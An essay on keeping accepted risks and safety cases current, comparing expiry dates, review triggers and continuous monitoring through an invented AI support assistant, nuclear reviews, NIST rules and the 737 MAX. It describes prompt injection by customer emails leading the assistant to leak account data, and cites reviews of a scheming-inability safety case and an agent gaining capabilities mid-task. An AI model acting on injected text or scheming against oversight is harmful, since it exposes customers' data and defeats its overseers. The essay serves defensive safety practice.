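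*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) covers 921 repositories and 5,800 records. About 63 per cent of the records started with the status "accepted" or an equivalent, without a "proposed" stage. The discussion may have taken place elsewhere, in a meeting or a chat, but a record written after the argument is over can easily leave out the doubts that a later reader would need to know about. The study also found mostly small correlations between how projects used the records and measures of quality, such as signs of poor design in the code and how long issues took to resolve. Neither measure has much to do with accepted risks, so the small correlations are only weak evidence against the records' value for safety.

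Studies inside companies are more encouraging. Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab (2023), in *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records*, introduced decision records at a company for two months, and the development teams found them useful. Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Architecture Decision Records in Practice*, interviewed seven people and then followed a company for three months. Cooperation between teams improved, and the records helped people pass on knowledge and decide what to document. Where the company stored the records greatly affected how useful people thought they were.

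Practitioners in the two-month study were already worried about keeping the documentation up to date. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether they were right, since the support assistant's acceptance took nine months to fail. *Lore* (2026) describes decision records kept in separate files as routinely going stale. It proposes storing the reasons for a change in the note that a developer attaches to it, so that the two can't become inconsistent. This would help when the code changes, but it wouldn't have helped with ADR 7, the email assistant's record from the first example, because the staff changed their habits while the code stayed the same.

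### Nobody has a duty to look

If the only rule is that a decision record stands until someone replaces it, no particular person ever has to check whether its conditions still hold. Even a well-written record can therefore prompt no action when those conditions fail.

Defenders can reply that the support team broke good practice long before month 9. Letting an assistant send emails by itself is a significant decision, so it deserved its own record, and whoever wrote it would have had to describe the context at the time. A careful team might well have caught the problem this way. But the writer could also have put "prompt injection: see ADR 12" and moved on, which is more or less what the reviewer in the example did.

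Brandes argues that a decision record should let someone who wasn't there explain the resulting status, tell what it covers, work the decision out again, and challenge it. Brandes proposes ten questions that a record should answer, and tested each by imagining a record that answered only the other nine and asking which of these four things a reader could no longer do. For an accepted risk, the most important questions are probably where and how long the status holds, and what must stay true for it to hold. If the record states what must stay true, a reader can tell that the status has lapsed even if nobody has revoked it.

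ADR 12 could have answered several of the questions in a few extra lines:

> **Decided by:** the head of support. **Covers:** the assistant as launched, for staff use. **Depends on:** either outsiders cannot add text to anything the assistant reads, or the assistant can only show text to staff. **Does not establish:** that the assistant is safe to connect to customers' emails, account records or outgoing mail. **Written challenges go to:** the security lead, who must answer within a week.

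The reviewer at month 9 would have found it hard to read this and move on. But the reviewers at months 3 and 6 were checking the accuracy of drafts and the limits on account access. They had no particular reason to open ADR 12, and better contents would not have helped them unless they opened it.

There is also little evidence yet that such records lead to better decisions. Brandes developed the questions alongside a format for decision records and tried them on invented cases and on the statements from online platforms. Brandes states that these trials don't show that organisations would adopt the format or decide better if they did.

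### Acceptances that lapse

An expiry date gives somebody a reason to review the record even if no one has noticed a problem. It also works without a list of dangerous changes, which is an advantage because the team that accepted the risk may not have foreseen the change that matters.

Nuclear power plants have a well-developed version of this, called a periodic safety review. *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes it as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of a plant's safety, typically done every ten years. A draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out the steps. The operator agrees with the regulator on the scope of the review and on which current standards to use. It examines 14 "safety factors", which range from the plant's design to its staff and emergency planning,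 then combines the results into one assessment of the whole plant and plans improvements. The IAEA says the review should take no more than three years.

One of the review's objectives is to find out how far the safety documentation remains valid. The IAEA's reasons for a ten-year interval include the combined effect of many plant modifications, which can harm safety or make the documentation harder to use, and changes in how people run the plant, in the surrounding area and in the staff's experience. Many of these changes happen slowly and may never produce a single event that would prompt a review.

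ADR 7 lapsed through a slow change of this kind, with no release or upgrade that a reviewer could have checked. A yearly check on whether staff still open the emails would have had a decent chance of catching it.

The IAEA also warns that waiting much longer than ten years could mean losing the knowledge of people who took part in the previous review. The same reasons point to a much shorter interval for software. Within nine months, there were changes to what the support assistant read, what it could look up and what it could do.

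The nuclear industry uses periodic reviews in addition to routine reviews, which cover modifications among other things, and special reviews after major events. According to the draft, the routine and special reviews are the primary means of ensuring safety. The IAEA also accepts that some countries prefer to deal with issues as they arise, provided this meets the same objectives.

### The US government's three-year rule

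The US government has applied end dates to its own computer systems. Its current guidance is the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Before an agency may use a system, a senior manager called the authorising official must accept the system's security and privacy risks in writing. The official can't delegate the acceptance or the signature.

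The authorisation document contains much that ADR 12 lacked. It gives the decision, the terms and conditions, and either an end date or a schedule for reviewing the risk. It can also list events that would prompt a review. When an authorisation with an end date expires, the agency has to reauthorise the system. If the official finds the risk of a running system unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, NIST requires the agency to halt the system.

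Federal policy long required agencies to reauthorise their systems every three years, or after a significant change. In November 2013 the White House budget office told agencies that they no longer needed a separate three-year process if they monitored their systems and made "ongoing authorization decisions". *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) requires a system to have an initial authorisation based on a complete review from scratch. The agency must also have a programme that monitors all the system's security controls often enough. The authorising official then reviews current information at set intervals and confirms each time that the risk is still acceptable.

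The government replaced one long interval between reviews with many short ones. Dempsey and colleagues give the example of an agency whose officials review high-impact systems every week, moderate-impact ones every two weeks and low-impact ones every month. Agencies may drop the end date only if their monitoring is robust enough to support these decisions. Under NIST's later guidance, the official can set a maximum period for weaker monitoring programmes, after which the authorisation expires.

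End dates are also useful when people leave. Under the 2018 guidance, a new authorising official has to review the existing decision and, if satisfied, sign to accept the risk personally. An official who is not satisfied can impose new conditions and let the old authorisation continue, but can't extend its end date that way. A software team could copy this with little effort by requiring whoever inherits the support assistant to sign ADR 12 or reopen it.

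Companies can also give end dates to single risks through security exceptions, which are permissions to depart from a security policy, usually because following it now would cost too much or break something. For example, a company might allow one team to run the support assistant without an input filter until 30 June. If the date only triggers an email, the team can ignore it. If the company's release system blocks new versions of the assistant until someone renews the exception, somebody will deal with it that day, though possibly in a hurry.

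### What periodic reviews find

The operating licence for Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station with four reactors, ran until November 2025. Its owner, Ontario Power Generation, reviewed the station to support a renewal and published the results in the *Darlington NGS Periodic Safety Review Summary Report* (2024). The review compared the station with modern standards, including some that its licence didn't require it to meet, and grouped the shortfalls into 23 issues. The reviewers thought ten of these could lead to practicable improvements, and proposed 35. They handled the other 13 differently, for example because the owner had already resolved the issue or was working on it, or because it had low safety significance.

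Of the 35 proposed improvements, 25 needed no new action because the owner was already tracking them in the plan from an earlier review, had an existing action that covered them, or had finished them. The other ten led to 17 new actions. Nearly all of these were to bring practices into line with the latest standards, assess additional components or update an inspection programme. The remaining one was to consider whether to adopt a newer building code for future work. The owner concluded that the station could run safely until 2035.

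The review arguably took a great deal of work to list mostly known problems. But some of those problems were in a plan because an earlier review had put them there, so they don't count against periodic reviews in general. A station with good routine reviews should also have few new problems left for the ten-year review to find. The results come from an owner that wanted its licence renewed, but a panel of outside experts examined the findings and the regulator's staff accepted the review's basis.

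At Pickering, another of its nuclear stations, Ontario Power Generation followed up an earlier review and identified 41 gaps, which fell under 14 issues from that review and only two new ones. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, views periodic reviews more favourably overall. It reports that they have made the adoption of safety improvements more systematic and have led to many upgrades, especially when owners refurbished their plants.

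This is moderately good evidence that periodic reviews lead to improvements, but the 17 actions mainly bring the Darlington station closer to modern standards, and the team had a large body of those standards to compare it with. A team that reviews ADR 12 has a much smaller job, which is to notice that two sentences about its own product are no longer true, but it has no external standard to check them against.

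### Renewal as a routine

People often give yearly renewals little thought. If last year's acceptance led to no known incident, the easiest course is to change the date and sign again. The developers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's test had the same difficulty, because nearly every earlier request had been fine.

A longer form may not help much because, as Brandes points out, a required field can be filled in without being answered. Among the real statements Brandes examined, one platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied a date from elsewhere so that it could upload the statement. Brandes had also written a format, and found the same weakness in the example records supplied with it. All five gave the same generic instructions for challenging a decision, though they covered very different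 subjects, and all five passed the automatic checks.

Reusing earlier information can also weaken a renewal. NIST encourages agencies to reuse as much of it as possible when they reauthorise a system, to limit time and expense. This is sensible for test results that still apply, but risky for assumptions, because an old assumption copied into a new document looks as if somebody has just checked it. The Ariane 5 engineers had a similar problem when they treated successful use on Ariane 4 as validation.

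A team can make a careless renewal less likely by asking, "What does the assistant read today, who can write to it, and what can it do with the result?" Someone has to look at the product to answer that, whereas it is easy to just say yes to "Do we still accept this risk?" It also helps if the person who answers is not the one who wants to ship the next feature.

### Choosing the interval

The other objection to end dates is that conditions can change before the date arrives. If a condition fails at a random moment and the team reviews it every *T* years, the failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 years on average and *T* years at worst, unless something else alerts the team. The average delay is 18 months with a three-year cycle and five years with a ten-year cycle.

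Shorter intervals cost more. Suppose a review costs *c*, the conditions fail on average *λ* times a year, and a failure then causes harm at a rate of *k* a year until the next review finds it. The expected cost per year is roughly

*c*/*T* + *λkT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λk*))

Suppose a review of ADR 12 costs $200 of staff time and the ADR's conditions have a one in five chance of failing each year. If failure meant only that staff saw wrong answers, costing the $100 a month estimated for month 3, the best interval between reviews would be about 15 months. If failure meant that customers' records leaked, costing $20,000 a month, the best interval would be about 33 days.

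The team has to choose the interval at launch, when it believes ADR 12's claim that the worst result is a wrong answer on a staff member's screen, so it would pick something like 15 months. This seems to me a deeper problem with expiry dates than careless renewal, because the date depends on the same judgement that the review is meant to test.

 A partial remedy is to start with a short interval and lengthen it only after a few reviews have found nothing.

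### Both rules applied to the support assistant

The support assistant became dangerous in month 9, when it began to send its own replies. The table shows when each rule would have required someone to look at ADR 12. It uses the same invented figures as before and includes only the losses from month 9 onwards.

| Rule | Required reviews in the first year | First required review after sending begins | Expected loss by then |
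|---|---|---|---|
| Stands until replaced | None | Never | $20,000 a month, with no end |
| Expires yearly | Month 12 | Month 12 | $60,000 |
| Expires every six months | Months 6 and 12 | Month 12 | $60,000 |
| Expires quarterly | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Month 9 or 12 | Almost nothing, or $60,000 |

If ADR 12 stays in force until it is replaced, no review ever comes due. Somebody may still reopen it after a customer complains or a journalist calls, but the rule does not require it.

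A yearly expiry takes effect at month 12, three months late. By then the team should expect about six successful thefts, each costing $10,000. It may not know about any of them, because the stolen data left in ordinary replies to people who had written in. A reviewer who asks only whether any incidents have occurred could renew ADR 12 for another year. Checking the record's two reasons against the product would show within minutes that neither is still true.

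With quarterly reviews, the result depends on whether the month 9 review happens to fall before or after the release. If it takes place just after, the team can switch off sending almost at once. If it takes place the day before and covers only the product as it then stands, the release goes unreviewed until month 12, and the team has paid for three reviews and still loses the same $60,000.

The earlier reviews could still have helped. By month 6, only one of ADR 12's two reasons held, so the team would have had to supersede it with a record that gave only that reason. Three months later, the reviewer of the sending feature would have opened the new record instead of ADR 12.

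## Reopening a decision when a named change occurs

Quarterly reviews of ADR 12 can fall a day too early to cover the sending feature, because the team picks the dates without knowing what it will build. When it accepts the risk, the team could instead list the changes that will require another review. A review trigger is a change or event that a team names in advance as a reason to review a decision again.

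People who favour triggers want to choose them at the start, because the team still remembers why it thought the risk was small and nobody is waiting to ship a feature that would set one off.

### Assumption-based planning

Around 1990 the research institute RAND was helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating trends, which is a poor guide when the world changes as abruptly as it did at the end of the Cold War. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe RAND's alternative. Planners take a plan that already exists and go through five steps:

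1. They list its important assumptions. An assumption is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. They work out which of these could fail within the period the plan covers, and how.
3. They choose signposts for the vulnerable ones. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail.
4. They take "shaping actions" to help the assumption hold.
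5. They take "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure.

A later book by Dewar, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for the assumptions a plan most depends on. Its example is a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The guest's availability is a load-bearing assumption, which is also vulnerable on a first date but probably safe for a spouse's birthday. The plan also assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Phoning ahead to reserve a table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour on Thursday whether you could borrow a car on Friday, in case yours breaks down, is a hedging action.

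Most plans contain dozens of assumptions, and nobody could watch them all. The ones that deserve a signpost are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

Good signposts can be hard to find. The Army assumed, for example, that it would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would be some evidence against the assumption, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven such cases in a row would not settle the matter. Signposts about technology were easier to find, because people can see a rival demonstrate a new weapon. Software teams can usually find clear signposts too, because they can check facts such as whether somebody has connected the assistant to the mailbox.

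It also helps to trace an assumption back to an early event that could undermine it. Dewar and colleagues retell the planner Peter Schwartz's story about Shell, which was considering an expensive platform in a North Atlantic gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices might fall if European countries dropped an informal agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35 per cent of their markets, which they might do if relations with Moscow improved. So Shell's planners looked for Soviet politicians who might improve those relations, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one. This gave Shell something to watch long before gas prices moved.

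There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar later reported that a typical application uncovers at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that nobody had stated. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the method's developer, and finding assumptions is only one part of the method.

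### Turning an assumption into a trigger

ADR 12 gives two reasons for accepting prompt injection in the support assistant. One is that outsiders cannot add text to anything the assistant reads. To turn this into a trigger, the team can write down the opposite, that outsiders *can* add such text, and list the ways in which it might come true. The assistant might start to read emails, web pages or uploaded files. A supplier might get permission to edit the help pages. Somebody might add a comment box to them. All of these are new sources of outside text, so the team writes:

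> **Reopen this decision before we add any new source of outside text.**

This trigger fires at month 3, when the team wants the assistant to read customers' emails, but the assistant only becomes dangerous at month 9.

The other reason is that the worst result would be a wrong answer on a staff member's screen. The team can treat this reason the same way, and the table shows some triggers the team might end up with.

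| Trigger | Assumption it protects | First fires |
|---|---|---|
| Any new source of outside text | Outsiders cannot add text to what the assistant reads | Month 3 |
| Any new kind of data that the assistant can look up | An attack can produce only a wrong answer | Month 6 |
| Any way for output to leave the company without a person's approval | Only staff see the assistant's mistakes | Month 9, or earlier if staff's screens load images from the web |
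| Any major release | None in particular | Whenever somebody calls a release "major" |

The review at month 3 should be short, and the team will probably accept the risk again because the expected loss is still low. But the team has to write a new record and can no longer cite the help pages as a reason.

A trigger written only in ADR 12 is not much use, because the developer who adds the mailbox may never open that record. The trigger works better as part of the release process. For example, the team could keep one configuration file that lists everything the assistant reads, and set its code repository to require the record owner's approval for any change to that file.

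Teams need outsiders to watch for some triggers. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide who will monitor each signpost, because the right people may work elsewhere, as when the Army relies on intelligence agencies to follow foreign technology. At the invented company, whoever controls editing rights to the help pages may work in marketing and not know that a safety decision depends on them.

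A change to the model is a sensible reason to reopen a safety decision, but the team can act on it only if they hear about the change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A supplier can solve most of this problem by letting customers stay on a fixed version, at least until it retires that version.

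A change can also happen in the middle of a task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, July 2026) reports comments by Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, on an incident during an OpenAI test. Alabi thought OpenAI had mistakenly relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start. A long-running agent can acquire new capabilities as it works, and in Alabi's view each such change should prompt a new review of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. No human committee could keep up with these reviews, so the triggers would have to be automatic.

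### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

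MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first included it so that the aircraft would handle acceptably in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. That version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees.

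MCAS went from having little power in rare conditions to having about four times the power in much more ordinary conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension to low speeds. Boeing also had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions or identified how much extra work the new version might give the crew.

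One of those assumptions was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Left alone, the enlarged MCAS would take about nine seconds to reach its full 2.5 degrees. The safety of the design therefore depended heavily on a quick response.

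The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting it, and cited NASA research in which working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's majority staff in 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in November 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in an internal document in 2015 and repeated the finding in six updates by 2018, but never gave the FAA the data.

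US law had a trigger for reassessment. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet the applicable standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems interact.

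The FAA also left it to the manufacturer to identify significant changes. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the transport department's inspector general concluded that the agency paid MCAS little attention in its reviews because Boeing had not flagged it as significant. Boeing's employees had an incentive not to flag it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in June 2013 a group of them worried that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

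Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts that are hard to misrepresent, though they were thinking of military opponents and bank robbers. At Boeing, the people whose work the trigger was supposed to cover gave the misleading description.

The events of 30 March 2016 show how poorly information about the MCAS redesign was shared. At 8:00, two senior managers approved the redesign, which let MCAS activate at lower speeds. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot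 training told the inspector general they did not.

Boeing could have attached a trigger to the original assessment instead of to the idea of a significant change:

> **This assessment assumes that MCAS operates only at high speed and moves the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Reopen it before either of these changes.**

Engineers can argue at length about whether a change is significant, but a numeric limit settles the question because 2.5 is plainly more than 0.6. Under a rule to reopen the assessment if the limit rose above 0.6, describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim would not have avoided a review. The team that worked on the low-speed version would have had to reopen the assessment by the morning of 30 March at the latest, and probably earlier, when it first wrote down the new limit.

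Reopening the decision might have helped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had been fully aware of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. But the review made this judgement after two crashes had shown where to look. There is also some evidence that a trigger can lead somebody to ask the right question and still get a wrong answer. In December 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague wrongly told the second employee that MCAS would shut down immediately.

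The Department of Transportation's inspector general later recommended that the FAA update the Changed Product Rule. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* still lists that recommendation as open.

### Rules for AI products

Regulators of AI products have had to decide which changes should reopen an approval, and they have mostly avoided long lists of dangerous ones.

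In the US, the maker of a cleared medical device must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a major change to what the device is for, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Repeated submissions would be awkward for a maker that wants to retrain its AI software every few months, so since December 2022 the law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

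For example, a company whose software looks for fractures in adults' X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release each version only if it is at least as accurate as the last. The company could do that as often as it liked, but the plan would not cover extending the software to children's X-rays.

Such a plan is the reverse of a review trigger, because the maker names the changes that do *not* reopen the decision. The ordinary rule still applies to all other changes.

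The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider is usually the first to judge whether a change qualifies, so the EU partly shares the FAA's difficulty.

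A high-risk system that was on sale before a cut-off date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, with some exceptions, including one for systems that public authorities use. A 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Exempting old products makes sense because their makers could not have designed them to rules that did not exist, but it also gives a company a reason to keep adding to an old system and to call each addition minor. The 737 MAX was similarly subject to a mix of old and new standards, some of which dated from the first 737's certification in 1967.

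The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to RAND's method. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. A company that signs must report why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if it has other good grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. New tools for the model or a serious incident could be enough. Besides these triggers, the code requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless, for instance, the model has not changed.

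The companies' own policies have also used both approaches, though the companies revise them often, so the version matters. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company reassesses a model if a significant change in how it is deployed means that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. This rightly connects the trigger to the old argument, but the company decides what is significant. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used numerical triggers, calling for a full assessment if a model showed a gain equivalent to four times more computing power than the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up.

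### A safety case without triggers

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found that a reader could not tell when the safety case would stop applying.

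One problem was that the case did not define the system. It might have covered the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. The reviewers could not tell how many copies DeepMind meant to run or what would happen when it updated the model. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

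This makes it very hard to write a trigger. Suppose DeepMind gave the model access to a new internal tool. If the safety case covered the model with its tools, someone should review it again, but if it covered only the model, nothing it covers would have changed. ADR 12 is a much more modest document, but it does state what the assistant reads and where its answers go.

DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers objected that nothing measurable fixed this limit. DeepMind also sets the alert thresholds in its tests low enough that, if a model stays below them, the company can assume that models built before the next round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers worried that DeepMind would meanwhile be working hard to improve some of the abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking. Planning,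 creativity and an understanding of what other people think make a model more useful, but could also help it to scheme.

They wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. More generally, they recommended that an AI safety case list the conditions for reassessing it, such as a model update, a jump in measured capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. It should also state the model version, the setting and the level of capability beyond which it no longer holds. Without this information, they argue, even a good safety case "degrades silently".

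The reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or published it as research. If it was research, the missing triggers matter less, because no decision depended on them. But a document that did support a release could just as easily have the same gaps.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

A problem with triggers is that a team can only name changes it has thought of. Dewar admits that planners cannot identify every way a plan could fail. Sometimes they think of the failure that later happens but dismiss it, as in the opening of Dewar's book, where one of a group of American officers in 1940 suggests that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii.

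Teams can prepare for some changes they cannot foresee by writing conditions that describe effects instead of causes. For example, a developer who published a Google Maps key in 2022 could have written "reopen this if the key can do anything except show maps". That condition would have covered Gemini, which the developer could not have named because it did not exist yet. The developer would still have had to keep checking what the key could do, because Google sent no warning when it gave old keys access to Gemini.

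A team can also list the safe changes, as the FDA does. In ADR 12, the team might write that the acceptance covers an assistant that reads the company's help pages and shows answers to staff. Rewriting a help page or redesigning the screen would not affect the acceptance, but any other change would reopen it. This rule would have reopened the decision at months 3, 6 and 9, even if nobody understood prompt injection in advance. Translating the interface into Spanish would also have triggered a review. A few unnecessary reviews like that seem acceptable if each takes ten minutes, though the team will be tempted to stop taking them seriously.

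Neither method helps if the team never noticed the assumption. For this case, Dewar advises showing the list to somebody new and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the newcomer to add something obvious. Dewar and colleagues also found that outsiders can be better than insiders at imagining what might change. A security tester who looked at ADR 12 for five minutes might well ask whether the staff's screens load images from the web, which nobody on the invented team had checked.

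Occasionally the product stays the same but people learn something new about it. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover an AI model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so a model can turn out to have been riskier all along than people thought. A trigger based only on product changes would miss this. The DeepMind review's list includes "new information about threats", which is vague, but a team could make it more definite by reopening its acceptance whenever somebody publishes a successful attack on a similar assistant.

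RAND's method also includes hedging actions, which limit the harm from changes that the triggers miss. For example, if the support assistant can look up only the account of the customer who wrote in, a hostile email can do much less harm even if every trigger fails. Adding this limit takes little extra work at month 6, when the team is already building the lookup.

### Small changes that add up

A team can also drift a long way without any single change being large enough to fire a trigger. Suppose the support team decides to reopen its acceptance whenever a release raises the expected loss by more than 25 per cent. After month 3 the expected loss is $100 a month. If each later release raises it by 20 per cent, then after *n* releases it is

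$100 × 1.2ⁿ

which passes the team's limit of $1,000 at the thirteenth release. None of the thirteen would have required a review.

The team should compare each release with the last version it reviewed, not with the release before. The second release is then already 44 per cent above the baseline, and the trigger fires. The FDA takes the same approach with device makers. They can make a series of small changes without a new submission, but they are supposed to compare each result with the version the FDA last cleared. A change control plan for an AI device should likewise assess the combined effect of all the planned changes as well as the effect of each one.

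For the 737 MAX, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. That is expensive for an aircraft, but Meta's rule of two is a version of the same check that takes a few minutes for a support assistant.

Triggers tied to a stated assumption are less prone to this problem than triggers based on size, because many assumptions fail suddenly. For example, the assumption that outsiders cannot add text becomes false with the first customer email, however few follow. Assumptions about quantities become false gradually, so the team needs a way to measure the total change, which can be difficult with AI models. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic counted improvements from fine-tuning in calendar months because it did not yet have a more precise way to estimate their effect.

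## Monitoring the safety argument continuously

A list of named changes would not have helped with ADR 7, the email assistant's record, because the record relied on staff opening the original emails, and no release or upgrade ended that habit. But if the support desk's software had logged how often staff opened the email first, the team might have seen the share fall from 95 per cent to 40 per cent over a few months.

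Some safety engineers want to monitor entire safety cases continuously by attaching measurements to the claims in the argument. A bad reading then shows which claim has failed and which others depended on it. This method suits assumptions that fail gradually. It also relies less on people to report their own changes, which was a weakness at Boeing.

### From maintenance to measurement

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes a failure much like that of ADR 7. Some British trains sound a buzzer when the driver passes a signal at danger, and the safety argument assumes that drivers will act on it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The argument then fails even though the buzzer works.

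Kelly and McDermid proposed five steps for keeping a safety case up to date:

1. Notice anything that may challenge it, such as a design change, a new regulation or data from operation.
2. Find the evidence, assumption or requirement that this challenges.
3. Follow the links through the argument to every claim that might depend on it.
4. Decide how to repair the damage.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, until the evidence supports it again.

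The main example is a nuclear reactor's control system, which has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the program that did the analysis. This weakens one branch of the argument, but the tests still comfortably support the claim. The engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected program. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and leave the main claim unchanged.

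A tool can follow the links in step 3, but it flags everything that a change might affect, and an engineer has to dismiss the false alarms. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for each dismissal. Whoever reviewed the support assistant at month 3 would have found this difficult, because ADR 12 said that outsiders could not add text to anything the assistant read, and the reviewer would have had to explain why that was still true when the assistant read customers' emails.

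More than twenty years later, companies still did most of this work by hand, according to *Safety Case Maintenance*, a 2021 review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima. The review covered 65 papers describing 26 methods. Seventeen of the methods could flag parts of a safety case that a change had not really affected, and only two could estimate how large a change's effect was.

Kelly and McDermid's process begins when somebody notices a challenge. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Habli and Pai wanted monitoring to start the process. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk based on that paper, Habli describes a cycle in which engineers identify and monitor what could undermine the argument, analyse the data and respond.

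This goes against the traditional view of safety cases. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises that view as holding that an argument was invalid from the start if engineers have to update it after the system enters service. The view fits Ariane 5, whose engineers never had a sound argument for reusing the alignment code, but it doesn't fit ADR 7, which was sound when the team wrote it and became unsound later.

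### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in a safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim counts as false. A chart of the assistant's response times is therefore an indicator only if some claim depends on them and the team has set a limit.

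*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of it. Crashes are lagging indicators, while unexpected activations of a car's emergency systems are leading ones. Under the standard, a manufacturer cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. When an indicator passes its limit, the manufacturer can fix the product, revise the safety case, or restrict how people use the product. For a fleet of cars, restrictions range from reducing speed to taking every car off the road.

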